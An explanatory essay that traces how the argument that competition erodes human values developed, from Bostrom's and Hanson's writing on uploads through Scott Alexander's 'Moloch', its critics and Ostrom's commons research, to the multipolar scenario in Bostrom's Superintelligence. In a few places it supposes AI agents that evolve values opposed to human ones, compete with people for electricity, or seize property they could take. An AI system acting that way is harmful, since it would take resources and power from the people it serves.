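# From "Moloch" to natural selection among AIs: how the argument that competition erodes values was restated after 2013

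## The argument before 2014: evolution could select against what people value

Writers on humanity's long-term future have warned that ordinary competition could slowly erode what people value. Suppose that a great many advanced minds, either human minds running as software or artificial intelligences, compete freely for resources. The kinds that spread fastest will make up more and more of the population, whether or not they have the traits that people care about, such as consciousness, friendship or a taste for music.

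In a paper drafted in May 2001 and published in 2004, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody has good grounds to trust evolution to preserve what people value. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, named this worry "Moloch" in a 2014 essay, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks applied it to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The matter is still open. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) distinguishes today's language models, which have absorbed many human values, from agents that replicate on their own. If selection acted on how well AI agents grow and reproduce independently, they could come to hold values that conflict with human ones. For instance, agents that need electricity to copy themselves might compete with people for it.

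### Natural selection in general terms

The argument needs natural selection to work on things other than animals and plants. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, explained why it can. He reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, in what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

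- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in fitness.

As long as these Lewontin conditions hold, the population evolves. Fitness here means only the rate at which a type spreads relative to its rivals, so a fit type need not be healthy, clever or good.

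Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules and the enzyme that copies them. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Fitness therefore depends on surroundings, and the remedy Bostrom eventually proposes is to change them.

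Firms, states or computer programs could evolve in this way, but that does not establish how strongly they do. Lewontin remarked that biologists had more than enough theory about selection among units other than individual organisms, but had directly verified almost none of it.

### Uploads and the return of Malthus

Selection acts slowly on humans, and in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) pointed out that people's wishes now differ greatly from what would maximise their fitness. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly anyone does, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

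The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that whenever the poor became better off, more of their children would survive, until population outgrew the food supply and incomes fell back to subsistence. Bostrom explained in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. When he wrote, the world economy had been growing at about 3 percent a year and the population at just over 1 percent. That gap exists because people want few children and because children take a long time to produce, and neither fact is permanent. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, have averaged nine children per woman. Bostrom thought Malthus would eventually be proved right if social and economic conditions stayed as they were.

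An upload, a human mind run as software after a detailed scan of a brain, would remove the biological delay. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out how such minds would affect wages. He assumed that designing an intelligence from scratch would be harder than copying one. Researchers would learn to model the brain's small parts, such as synapses and cells, then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. The copies would be adults who already had a profession and needed no upbringing, so their number could grow as fast as factories built the hardware.

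His example is a contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees, provided that the copy can expect to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high, the copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body. As long as wages stay above her minimum, the same reasoning supports making more copies. A few uploads who think like this are enough to push every contract lawyer's pay down to roughly the lowest amount that any one of them will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of the upload who accepts that amount. This is the Malthusian condition, in which population outgrows wealth and income per head falls toward subsistence.

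Falling wages also select among values, because the people who multiply are those who find life worth having even when it is hard or short. Lenders speed this up, since candidates with the most extreme and pliable values are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected attitudes to death to shift too. An upload who regards the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party will take profitable gambles that others refuse. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run. The winners would spend on whatever brought the best long-term return, including some leisure, and would give up unprofitable "frills".

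The problem is pressing because selection could act quickly. If one type leaves a fraction *s* more copies per generation than its rival, the ratio between them after *n* generations is the starting ratio multiplied by (1 + *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 10 percent advantage, a type that begins as one in a million needs about 145 generations to reach half the population. That takes about 3,600 years if a generation lasts 25 years, which is enough time for laws and customs to change many times, but only about four years if a generation lasts ten days. Bostrom put the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less.

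Hanson was fairly optimistic. He expected total wealth to rise, so that ordinary people who owned a share of it could stop working and still get richer. He thought governments should at most tax uploads, because banning them would only delay the change and make it more sudden. He also thought that people who prefer many poor copies to one rich self lose nothing by their own standards, much as parents accept the expense of children. But his forecast covers a period in which uploads remain recognisably human. He wrote that the upload era would end once people learned to merge minds or split off parts of them, and that the future would then become especially hard to predict, which is roughly where Bostrom's more pessimistic account begins.

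### The race for space

Four years later, Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a civilisation that spreads between the stars by launching "seeds", which land, grow a colony and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each goes to whoever arrives first. With enough variety among colonists and enough time, only those who travel at the highest average speed a lineage can sustain remain at the frontier.

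Let *x* be the distance between one landing and the next and *T* the time between them. Let *R* be the resources a colony has gathered for launching, *C* the resources each seed requires, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Each colony then delivers *G* = *R*/(*CA*) seeds to the next stop. Frontier colonists maximise the speed *x*/*T* subject to *G* being at least 1, and at a stable frontier *G* is exactly 1. If *G* were higher, some lineage could give up a little growth for a little more speed and pull ahead of the rest. So each colony grows enormously and uses its resources to launch seeds, of which one succeeds on average, a process Hanson compared to a wildfire burning through the "cosmic commons".

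Hanson built the model to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he left property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies for later work to add. Bostrom (2002) took the model as a warning. In *Existential Risks*, he classed the erosion of core values by evolution as a "whimper", his term for a slow ending to humanity's future, and treated Hanson's race as a related case. This erosion was one of two specific whimpers to which he gave significant probability. He warned that such a process might be impossible to halt once it had started.

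### Two ways for evolution to go wrong

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will continue to produce more complex, more intelligent and more worthwhile forms of life because it has done so until now. His first objection was that the past record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out at an early stage on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, everyone able to consider the question would still live on one of the others. His second was that even a trend that was nearly inevitable in the past can stop. He developed the second objection through two scenarios in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing and the result is still terrible.

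Bostrom called the first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Uploads become common, and engineers learn to isolate single faculties of a mind and connect them to faculties taken from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. An upload then has no reason to be good at arithmetic or language when it can rent a module for either. Eventually it can hand even its personal decisions to an executive module that has scanned its goals. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out over time. The result may be a rich and technically advanced economy of modules and colonies of modules in which nothing has experiences, which Bostrom called "an uninhabited society".

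One objection is that a mathematics module might have to fit its language module, and both might have to fit the executive, so closely that the most efficient bundle would be about the size and shape of a human mind. Bostrom granted that this was possible but saw no compelling reason to count on it. Human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurons, which cannot copy modules at will or send large amounts of data from one brain to another.

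The catastrophe he described is a world of machines that feel nothing, so that nobody is there to benefit from the wealth. He did not consider it a loss in itself for machines to replace biological humans, because he saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind running on neurons and one running on silicon. In his view, a future full of conscious machines with lives worth living would not be a catastrophe of this kind.

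In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", consciousness survives but the things that make it worth having disappear. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and parenting for their own sake because enjoying them helped their ancestors reproduce. In a future economy, fitness might instead require uninterrupted drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Biologists know of one mechanism that might preserve play and art. Animals often advertise hidden qualities through displays that take too many resources to fake, such as the peacock's tail, and human dancing and poetry may work the same way. Bostrom doubted that this would be enough. Much natural display serves sexual selection, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors could also inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities with fewer resources than any display would take, just as lenders already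 prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as evidence of wealth. Many such displays also have no value in themselves. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed for rank by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom used the term eudaemonic agents for those who keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Fitness-maximising rivals could outcompete them in two senses. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of the population with an ever smaller fraction of the wealth. Bostrom regarded the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported good lives. But he wanted to maximise the total resources eudaemonic agents hold, so he did not consider a shrinking share harmful in itself. He allowed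 that unfeeling, property-owning robots might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more in absolute terms.

### Why he thought only a single power could stop it

Bostrom rejected the idea that the fitter agents would deserve to inherit the world. A plague that killed all mammals would have proved fitter than they were, but nobody would call that a good result. He thought the possible remedies were to keep the unwanted types from arising or to change the conditions that make them fit.

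Bostrom judged that the first approach, preventing new types from arising, would fail. Copying errors are easy to prevent, since an upload can check a copy against the original before running it. But new combinations of modules may behave in ways that nobody predicted, and people change as they mature, acquire new abilities or pick up new ideas. Preventing all of this might require an unchanging society with no experiments and no enhancement, which Bostrom found undesirable in itself. In any case, some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them to spread. They would multiply from the start, and he could see no practical and ethical way to remove them.

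The remaining option is to change the rules that determine which types spread, which Bostrom called modifying the fitness function. A government could ban outsourcing or, more efficiently, tax it and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. Bostrom gave three reasons not to rely on people who value such a life to pay for it themselves. First, more productive agents could rob the others by force or through favourable laws. Second, over the ages some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, would change their values, and as many agents would have to change in the other direction to replace them. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, so even if a million people all want it to exist in the far future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

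Suppose one country imposes the tax. It produces less than it could, while a rival that puts everything into production grows faster. In time the first country becomes marginal, disappears or repeals its policy. The policy suppressed selection among its citizens but not among countries. A state that foresees this may drop its subsidies long before a rival overtakes it. Lewontin described natural cases in which selection at two levels pulls in opposite directions. In the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle spreads within cells at the expense of the normal one, but organisms that carry only the mutant die, so selection among organisms protects the normal form. In Bostrom's case, selection among countries works against whatever was protected within a country.

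Only a power without rivals escapes this selection. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It need not be internally uniform or intrude much on daily life. The danger is that a bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, as a state that ruins itself does.

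Bostrom did consider one way eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. If the two kinds of agent fought over resources, the less efficient side would not have to die out as a weaker plant species might, because intelligent agents can form alliances. With technology that made commitments permanent and verifiable, some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe for good. But that coalition would be a kind of singleton, reached through a destructive and risky war.

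### The six premises

Bostrom did not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into six premises:

1. **Fast copying.** Advanced minds can multiply so quickly that population outgrows wealth and selection works within years.
2. **Unavoidable variation.** Types that put spreading ahead of everything else will arise, however accurate the copying.
3. **Valued traits cost competitiveness.** Minds that keep consciousness, or activities worth having for their own sake, spread more slowly than minds that drop them.
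4. **No local exit.** A person, group or state that protects these traits alone falls behind those that do not.
5. **What is lost is worthwhile conscious life.** The harm does not lie in the end of biological humanity.
6. **Only a singleton can prevent it.** Any lesser power remains subject to selection from outside.

The argument depends most on the third premise. If a rich inner life did not reduce productivity, a country could protect it without falling behind, and the fourth and sixth premises would lose their force. Bostrom also gave the least support for this premise. He argued that nobody can be confident it is false, which gives optimists reason to doubt but falls well short of showing that it is true.

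Bostrom wrote that there is no strong reason to assume either that the dystopian course is the default or that it isn't, and he recommended agnosticism. The singleton is his answer to what it would take to avoid this outcome if things are heading there. He left open whether anyone should work toward a singleton now, since a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

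## "Meditations on Moloch": how a multipolar trap works

Bostrom set his scenarios among uploads in a future economy. Ten years later, in his blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander looked for the same process in familiar places, such as fisheries, factories, schools and parliaments. He described fourteen situations that he thought shared one principle, and called them multipolar traps. In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by sacrificing some value, so all of them sacrifice it and end up worse off. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several powers and none above them, the opposite of Bostrom's singleton.

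### A system that nobody chose

Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In the second part of *Howl*, the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for whatever fills the world with prisons, smokestacks, armies and banks. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of the meaning but not all of it. He read the poem as an answer to the old question of what produces prisons and asylums when the earth could be fair and people could be happy.

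Alexander wanted to explain how harms can persist even when nobody wants them. He used a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a parody of scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another although everybody hates it. She tells him that they should stop, then. The joke works because they can't. Alexander did not believe that Moloch was a real demon, but he thought that picturing a civilisation as a person with a will makes it easier to notice that it has none, and that there may therefore be no villain to overthrow.

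His first illustration, which he developed from a passing remark of Bostrom's, is a country with two rules. The first requires every citizen to spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks. The second requires citizens to unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Everyone, including the leaders, may hate these rules, but each person obeys because they expect the others to. If they could all agree to stop at the same moment, the system would end without harming anyone.

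Alexander admitted that the example was contrived. Unlike in his later examples, nobody in this country gets ahead of anybody else by taking the shocks. Competitors in a multipolar trap give up something they value for an advantage over their rivals, much as Moloch's worshippers gave up what they loved most for victory in war. The advantage disappears once every rival has done the same. *Notes on Moloch*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes that everyone ends up with the same relative status as before and a worse absolute one.

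### The fish farms

Alexander took his most precise example from his own earlier critique of libertarianism. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm produces waste that lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand farms pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm installs one, each earns $700 a month.

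Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own pollution and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and start to copy him. If *k* farms run without a filter, each earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars. Together, the farms earn 700 × (1,000 − *k*) dollars.

| Filters switched off | Farm without a filter earns | Farm with a filter earns | Whole lake earns |
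|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off their filter gains $299 a month, whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so together the farms are $700 a month worse off. The owners who cause the damage are also slow to suffer from it, because until 300 filters are off, they still earn more than the $700 a month that universal filtering would bring them. Once all the filters are off, no owner can repair the lake alone, and turning one filter back on would lose its owner $299 a month.

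By the time 400 filters are off, Steve is earning $600 and would prefer the old arrangement. He proposes a pact to run their filters, and everyone signs except one man, Mike, who now earns $999. Before long some of the signers want what Mike has, and the pact unravels. It could have survived, since the signers would still make some money as long as fewer than 700 farms stayed outside, so they could tolerate Mike and even a few hundred like him. The pact fails because each signer can gain $299 by leaving, unless he expects his departure to make the others leave too.

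### Giving in and dying out

Until 700 filters are off, the same thousand people own the farms and still want a clean lake, even as they change what they do. Beyond that point, a farm with a filter loses money every month, and an owner who refuses to turn theirs off will eventually go bankrupt. Competition then reduces the number of owners who care about clean water, rather than only changing how owners act.

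Alexander didn't make this distinction himself, but his examples fit it. Some are choice traps, in which competitors decide to make the sacrifice. Governments would rather build hospitals than missiles, but each arms because its neighbours do. Cities and states cut taxes and regulations to attract businesses from one another. Parents take second jobs to outbid other parents for houses near good schools. When they all do this, each family gets the house it would have had anyway and has less time with its children.

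The others are replacement traps, in which those who refuse the sacrifice disappear. Alexander imagined rats that arrive on an empty island, live well and make art. They multiply until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. After enough generations no rat makes art, even if no rat ever changed its mind about it, and any sect that revives it dies out. Alexander described the spread of farming in the same way. Early farmers may have lived worse than foragers, but farming peoples outcompeted foraging ones. A garment manufacturer who pays decent wages loses customers to cheaper rivals and closes. A cancer cell that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more descendants than its cooperative neighbours, until the body dies.

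Only the replacement traps work by natural selection. They require the Lewontin conditions: the rats must differ in their habits, their offspring must inherit those habits, and the habits must affect survival. An arms race needs none of these conditions. Two governments with identical aims would still arm against each other, and they could do it within a year, without any generations passing. But an arms race does depend on foresight, since governments arm because they can imagine an invasion. Natural selection needs no foresight, so a tumour can grow even though its cells can't anticipate anything.

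The difference also determines whether a remedy can restore what was lost. If the fish farmers could enforce their pact, they would have the filters running again the next month, because they still wanted a clean lake. But doubling the island's food supply after the last artistic rats had died would not bring back their art. Bostrom's argument concerns permanent losses like this.

Alexander's general principle was that those who accept the sacrifice prosper and those who don't "die out", which describes replacement. He applied it to all the examples, including those in which nobody dies out. Treating the two kinds of case alike is partly justified, because the threat of replacement often makes a choice feel forced. A government that keeps its taxes high may lose businesses and jobs until a more compliant one takes office. Imitation also blurs the distinction. When farmers copy Steve, his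 practice spreads much as a successful variant would, even though the farmers stay. But evidence for one kind of trap doesn't automatically support the other. For example, states clearly waste money on weapons, but that doesn't show that competition is breeding the love of art out of anyone.

The blogger Artir made a related complaint in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply written around the end of 2015. He thought Alexander had grouped several different problems together so that they looked like one enormous problem. In a dollar auction, for instance, odd bidding rules lead people to pay as much as $10 for a one-dollar bill. Artir blamed ignorance, since the game collapses once someone explains to the bidders where it leads. Alexander had also described a vision of Moloch while looking down on the casinos of Las Vegas, but Artir thought the casinos owed more to quirks of the human brain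 than to any failure to cooperate. He also asked what value two prisoners sacrifice in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in which each does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. They lose years of freedom but don't give up an ideal to get ahead.

### Do people stay in choice traps?

Artir's main objection was that Alexander assumed complete selfishness. He suggested that people who were only 95 percent selfish could escape many of the traps. Even real prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Most people also deal with the same partners repeatedly, so they can return favours or punish betrayals. In the country of electric shocks, somebody would eventually tell the family over dinner that the system was absurd. The relatives would agree instead of killing anyone, and the idea would spread from one group of friends to another. This assumes that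 nobody at the dinner would inform on the others, but Artir was right that formal models of such traps usually leave out family and friendship.

His figure of 95 percent was not meant literally, and in the fish-farm example it would not be enough. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other owners a total of $999. If he cares about another owner's dollar one twentieth as much as his own, he counts that harm as about $50 and still switches the filter off. To keep it on for the others' sake, he would have to care about their money roughly 30 percent as much as his own.

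In Artir's solution, which does not rely on kindness, the farmers draw up a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign it, and register it with a court. Each farmer earns $700 a month if everyone signs and nothing if he refuses, so he signs. The court then fines anyone who switches off his filter, which removes the gain from doing so. One farmer might refuse to sign unless the others paid him. If he demanded *P* dollars from each, he would earn 700 + 999*P* and the others would each earn 700 − *P*, but the lake would still yield $700,000 in all. Whether he could do this depends on whether he had a right to pollute in the first place, which the court would also have to decide.

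Alexander could accept most of this. He had called coordination the one good way out of a trap and described it as an agreement plus a means of enforcing it, and Artir's contract with its court has both. They disagree about who has to do the enforcing. Artir distinguished government, a state with general authority over a population, from governance, any arrangement of rules and penalties, including the codes of pirate crews and prison gangs.

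The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it, and many officials concluded that only a government could save fisheries, forests and water supplies from their users. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades collecting evidence on whether they were right. She and her colleagues read through more than 500 case studies and found usable records on 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of coastal fishers. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among those that governments ran. Among the fishers, 33 groups had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation.

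Scholars choose which commons to write about, so these numbers don't measure how often users succeed in general, but they do refute the claim that users can never succeed. Laboratory experiments helped show why some do. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight people tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on what everybody put in. Game theory predicted that selfish players would together put 64 tokens into the shared investment, although the group would earn much more at 36. Players who could not talk to one another put in even more than 64. When the experimenters let them talk, they overused the shared investment less and earned more, even though nothing enforced their promises.

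The groups that organised themselves in the field had all settled who could use the resource and how much each could take, and they watched for cheats and punished them. Ostrom's team found no group that used the "grim" threat that theorists had often assumed cooperation would rest on. On the lake, that threat would mean that everyone switches off their filters for good as soon as one owner does. In the arrangements that lasted, penalties tended to start very low and rise for repeat offenders. Under such rules, the other owners on the lake would probably fine Mike a little at first and keep filtering.

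The same rules also limit how far the evidence applies. Users can manage a resource together partly because they keep other people out. A commenter on Artir's post pointed to the fishers of Port Lameron Harbour, who claim eleven miles of coast and defend it against outsiders. Ostrom's users also tended to know one another and to be able to meet and talk. Where users were strangers who could not communicate, the gloomy predictions held up fairly well. Her findings are therefore strong evidence against treating choice traps as hopeless. They are weaker evidence about replacement traps, where the rivals may be newcomers who never joined the agreement and where willingness to cooperate may be one of the traits that die out.

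### Is anything dying out?

Replacement works quickly only when competition is severe. The garment manufacturer in Alexander's example cannot raise wages because his rivals would undercut him at once. That is true by definition under perfect competition: many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter the market, buyers know every price, and transport is free. The price then falls to the cost of making one more item, which leaves nothing for generosity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, argued that people who despair over Moloch tacitly assume something close to this, and so believe that a competitor must make every sacrifice it can to gain an advantage. Artir had earlier made a similar objection, that real firms have other options. PayPal and its rival X.com exhausted themselves competing in 1999 and then merged in 2000.

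Mowshowitz went through the fourteen examples and found that almost none had turned out as badly as the theory implies. Most military budgets stay at a moderate share of the economy, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike. Foragers never died out completely, and almost all cells in a body are not cancerous. Science is a more mixed case. Alexander had pointed out that a researcher who adopts stricter statistics on her own gets fewer striking results, and that a journal that prints negative findings looks duller than its competitors. Mowshowitz replied that scientists had begun to challenge poor methods together and that standards were improving. He gave up only on the US Congress.

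A list like this is good evidence about choice traps, which ought to close within years if they close at all, but weaker evidence about replacement, which can take far longer. Suppose one person in a hundred belongs to a type that leaves 1 percent more descendants per generation than everyone else. That type needs about 460 generations to reach half the population, or more than 11,000 years for humans, and a survey of the world in any single century would show almost no change. Mowshowitz's stronger point was that people had a great deal they valued even before they escaped the Malthusian trap, so modern wealth cannot be the whole reason valued things survive. He ended by asking what the reason is. He also conceded that whatever has protected people so far would not hold against artificial general intelligence or some other very powerful optimiser.

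Alexander had asked himself the same question, and in the essay he answered much of what his critics later said. One answer is that resources are unusually plentiful now. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while competition among them hardly matters. He thought humanity was living through such a period, which leaves room for art and philosophy. Another answer is that beyond some point cruelty becomes inefficient, because a slave without food or sleep does little work. He relied on the historian John Moes, who thought the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. Artir cited the economic historian Robert Fogel for the opposite view. If Fogel was right, this restraint is weaker than Alexander supposed, because competition could reward a great deal of cruelty before reaching the limit.

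Competition often rewards what people value, and this is the answer that bears most directly on Bostrom's third premise. The owner of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia may want to cut every possible cost, but Americans will stop buying if the quality falls too far, and workers will leave if he treats them too badly. Politicians also have to please voters. Under these conditions a competitor who sacrifices what people value falls behind. Alexander stressed how easily competition can stop rewarding it. A new pesticide might raise yields and make customers ill without their knowing the cause. A baby boom might leave five workers competing for each job. And if the plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird that neither its customers nor its workers care about, nothing in the market protects the bird. Artir replied that an independent laboratory, the government or the customers themselves would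 eventually find out about the pesticide and that the growers could be sued, though he admitted that suing poor farmers in another country would be difficult.

Selection requires heredity as well as variation and differences in birth rate, so it can also fail when traits don't pass reliably from parents to children. Alexander discussed the Quiverfull movement, Christians who believe God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its writers calculated that if they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right if the children stay, but by the movement's own account about 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate a couple with eight children raises fewer than two who remain, and the movement shrinks unless it attracts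 converts.

### Can one group opt out?

Alexander thought that a community that has escaped a trap cannot stay out of it while its neighbours remain inside. He imagined a "walled garden", a society that subordinates its markets to human interests and refuses to develop dangerous technologies. The people outside accept no such limits. Sooner or later the garden faces their armies, cheaper goods or diseases, and it must then copy them, spend more and more on its defences, or collapse. The garden is in the same position as Bostrom's country that taxes outsourcing, but it can lose in more ways.

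Alexander saw the appeal of concentrated authority. He described a monarch as standing outside every competition, with nothing left to win and so no reason to sacrifice anything, though he added that a country with such a ruler risks getting a Stalin. Several readers objected that real monarchs do compete, because they need generals and officials who could remove them. Artir added that kings also compete with other kings, so the argument would work only for a monarch of the whole world. Alexander ultimately went further and put his hope in a superintelligent AI that shares human values, because he expected advancing technology to remove the limits that now restrain competition.

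Small communities that try to protect their values from competition have so far fared better than "Meditations on Moloch" suggested. Artir cited research that found no general race to the bottom in pollution or environmental certification, although another study did find one in laws that protect employees from dismissal. Canada and Mexico remain independent even though neither has an army that could stop the United States. However, their safety depends on how their neighbour behaves, which a community cannot control by itself.

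Alexander more or less took Bostrom's second premise, unavoidable variation, for granted, since his stories always include a sect that drops art or a farmer who won't sign. He gave many more illustrations than Bostrom of the third premise, that valued traits reduce competitiveness. But most of the vivid ones are choice traps, and his own coffee plantation example shows that the premise fails wherever customers, workers or voters can insist on what they value. He stated the fourth premise, that there is no local exit, more bluntly than Bostrom did, but Ostrom's fisheries and today's small states suggest that a local exit can last as long as outsiders stay out or hold back.

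## What advanced technology does to the traps, in the essay and in Bostrom's Superintelligence

Alexander compared incentives to the slope of the land, which determines where a river runs, and the sea at the river's end to a world with nothing worth having left in it. He gave four reasons why competition had not yet destroyed most of what people value: excess resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters.

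Alexander called coordination a good reason and the other three bad ones. Those three depend on conditions that nobody arranged and that new technology could end.

### How technology removes the limits

A trap forms when someone can gain an advantage by giving up a value, and inventions create such opportunities. Before the steam engine, for instance, manufacturers had little to gain from filling the air with smoke.

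Some inventions remove physical limits. With stimulants, sedatives and satellite tracking, a slaveholder could drive his slaves harder, and with a good enough robot he would not need them. A sect that wants as many members as possible can grow only slowly by having children, since each one takes nine months of pregnancy and about eighteen years of care, but a sect of uploaded minds could copy its members.

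Copying would also end the period of plenty. Alexander relied here on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he listed in one version of the essay among his reading for that month. In 2004 Bostrom had put the doubling time of an upload population at days or less. In the book he wrote of minutes, with the copies soon filling all available hardware. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group on the book, pointed out that settling space would not restore plenty for long either, because the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Between the hundredth and the two-hundredth year of expansion, that volume would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled every year would multiply by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

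The population can multiply in minutes only while there are idle computers to fill. After that, it can grow no faster than factories build new computers. Selection could still be quick, because an owner can delete one kind of worker and run another on the same machine.

Companies and governments need to satisfy humans only as long as humans have something to offer. Alexander expected robots to replace workers of low ability first, then average ones, then the most gifted. People without wages or savings can't be customers either, so companies would have no reason to care what most people want. He thought democracy was less obviously vulnerable, but ideas can spread because they are catchy rather than true, and a ruling party that learned to manufacture charisma could win votes without serving the voters.

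That leaves coordination, which technology could strengthen or weaken. The internet helps people find allies and start political movements. But Alexander thought coordination works only if those who agree on the rules have more than half of the force and nobody has found a way to make enforcement impossible. He worried about untraceable markets that no government could shut down. He found them attractive while governments wasted so much effort on foolish things, but he expected people to regret them after an accident with a biological or nuclear weapon. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would hold most of the power almost by definition, so people could not coordinate against it.

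### An economy of copies

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if machines matched human minds and no single power took control. He assumed little regulation, secure property rights and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital workers. This scenario draws heavily on Hanson's work.

Bostrom's main comparison is between human workers and horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, so people wanted more of them. Cars and tractors then replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Machines have so far mostly raised human wages, but they could likewise go from complementing human labour to replacing it. Wages would then fall to roughly the cost of running a machine that does the same job, which may be less than a person needs for food. The number of American horses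 later recovered to almost 10 million because more people could afford to ride for pleasure. Rich customers might similarly pay extra for human artists or athletes, though Bostrom did not know how common such tastes would be.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the reading group discussed, expects smart machines will always complement human labour. He thinks the people who work best with them will grow rich and hire others as coaches and companions. *Superintelligence 17* grants that complementarity has held so far. But once a machine can do everything a person can, an employer would seem to have little reason to pay the person more than it costs to run the machine. Cowen also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the weaker party can gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on.

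Unlike horses, humans own capital. About 30 percent of world income has long gone to owners of capital and 70 percent to workers. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners, and even small savings could grow into fortunes. But many people have no savings, and in Denmark and Sweden about 30 percent of the population reported negative wealth. Bostrom thought a single government could still support everyone on Earth for about the share of income that many countries now give in foreign aid.

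He also expected machines to earn better returns than people, unless people could trust machines to invest for them. Suppose humans begin with 90 percent of all capital and earn 5 percent a year, machines earn 10 percent, and everyone reinvests everything. After a century, humans own about 130 times as much as they did at the start but only 8 percent of the total. Bostrom had allowed for this case in 2004, in which a shrinking share is still a growing amount. This outcome depends on the machines respecting property they could perhaps seize. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, is more hopeful, judging that biological humans would probably do well if they held some investments, escaped large-scale theft and did not multiply too fast.

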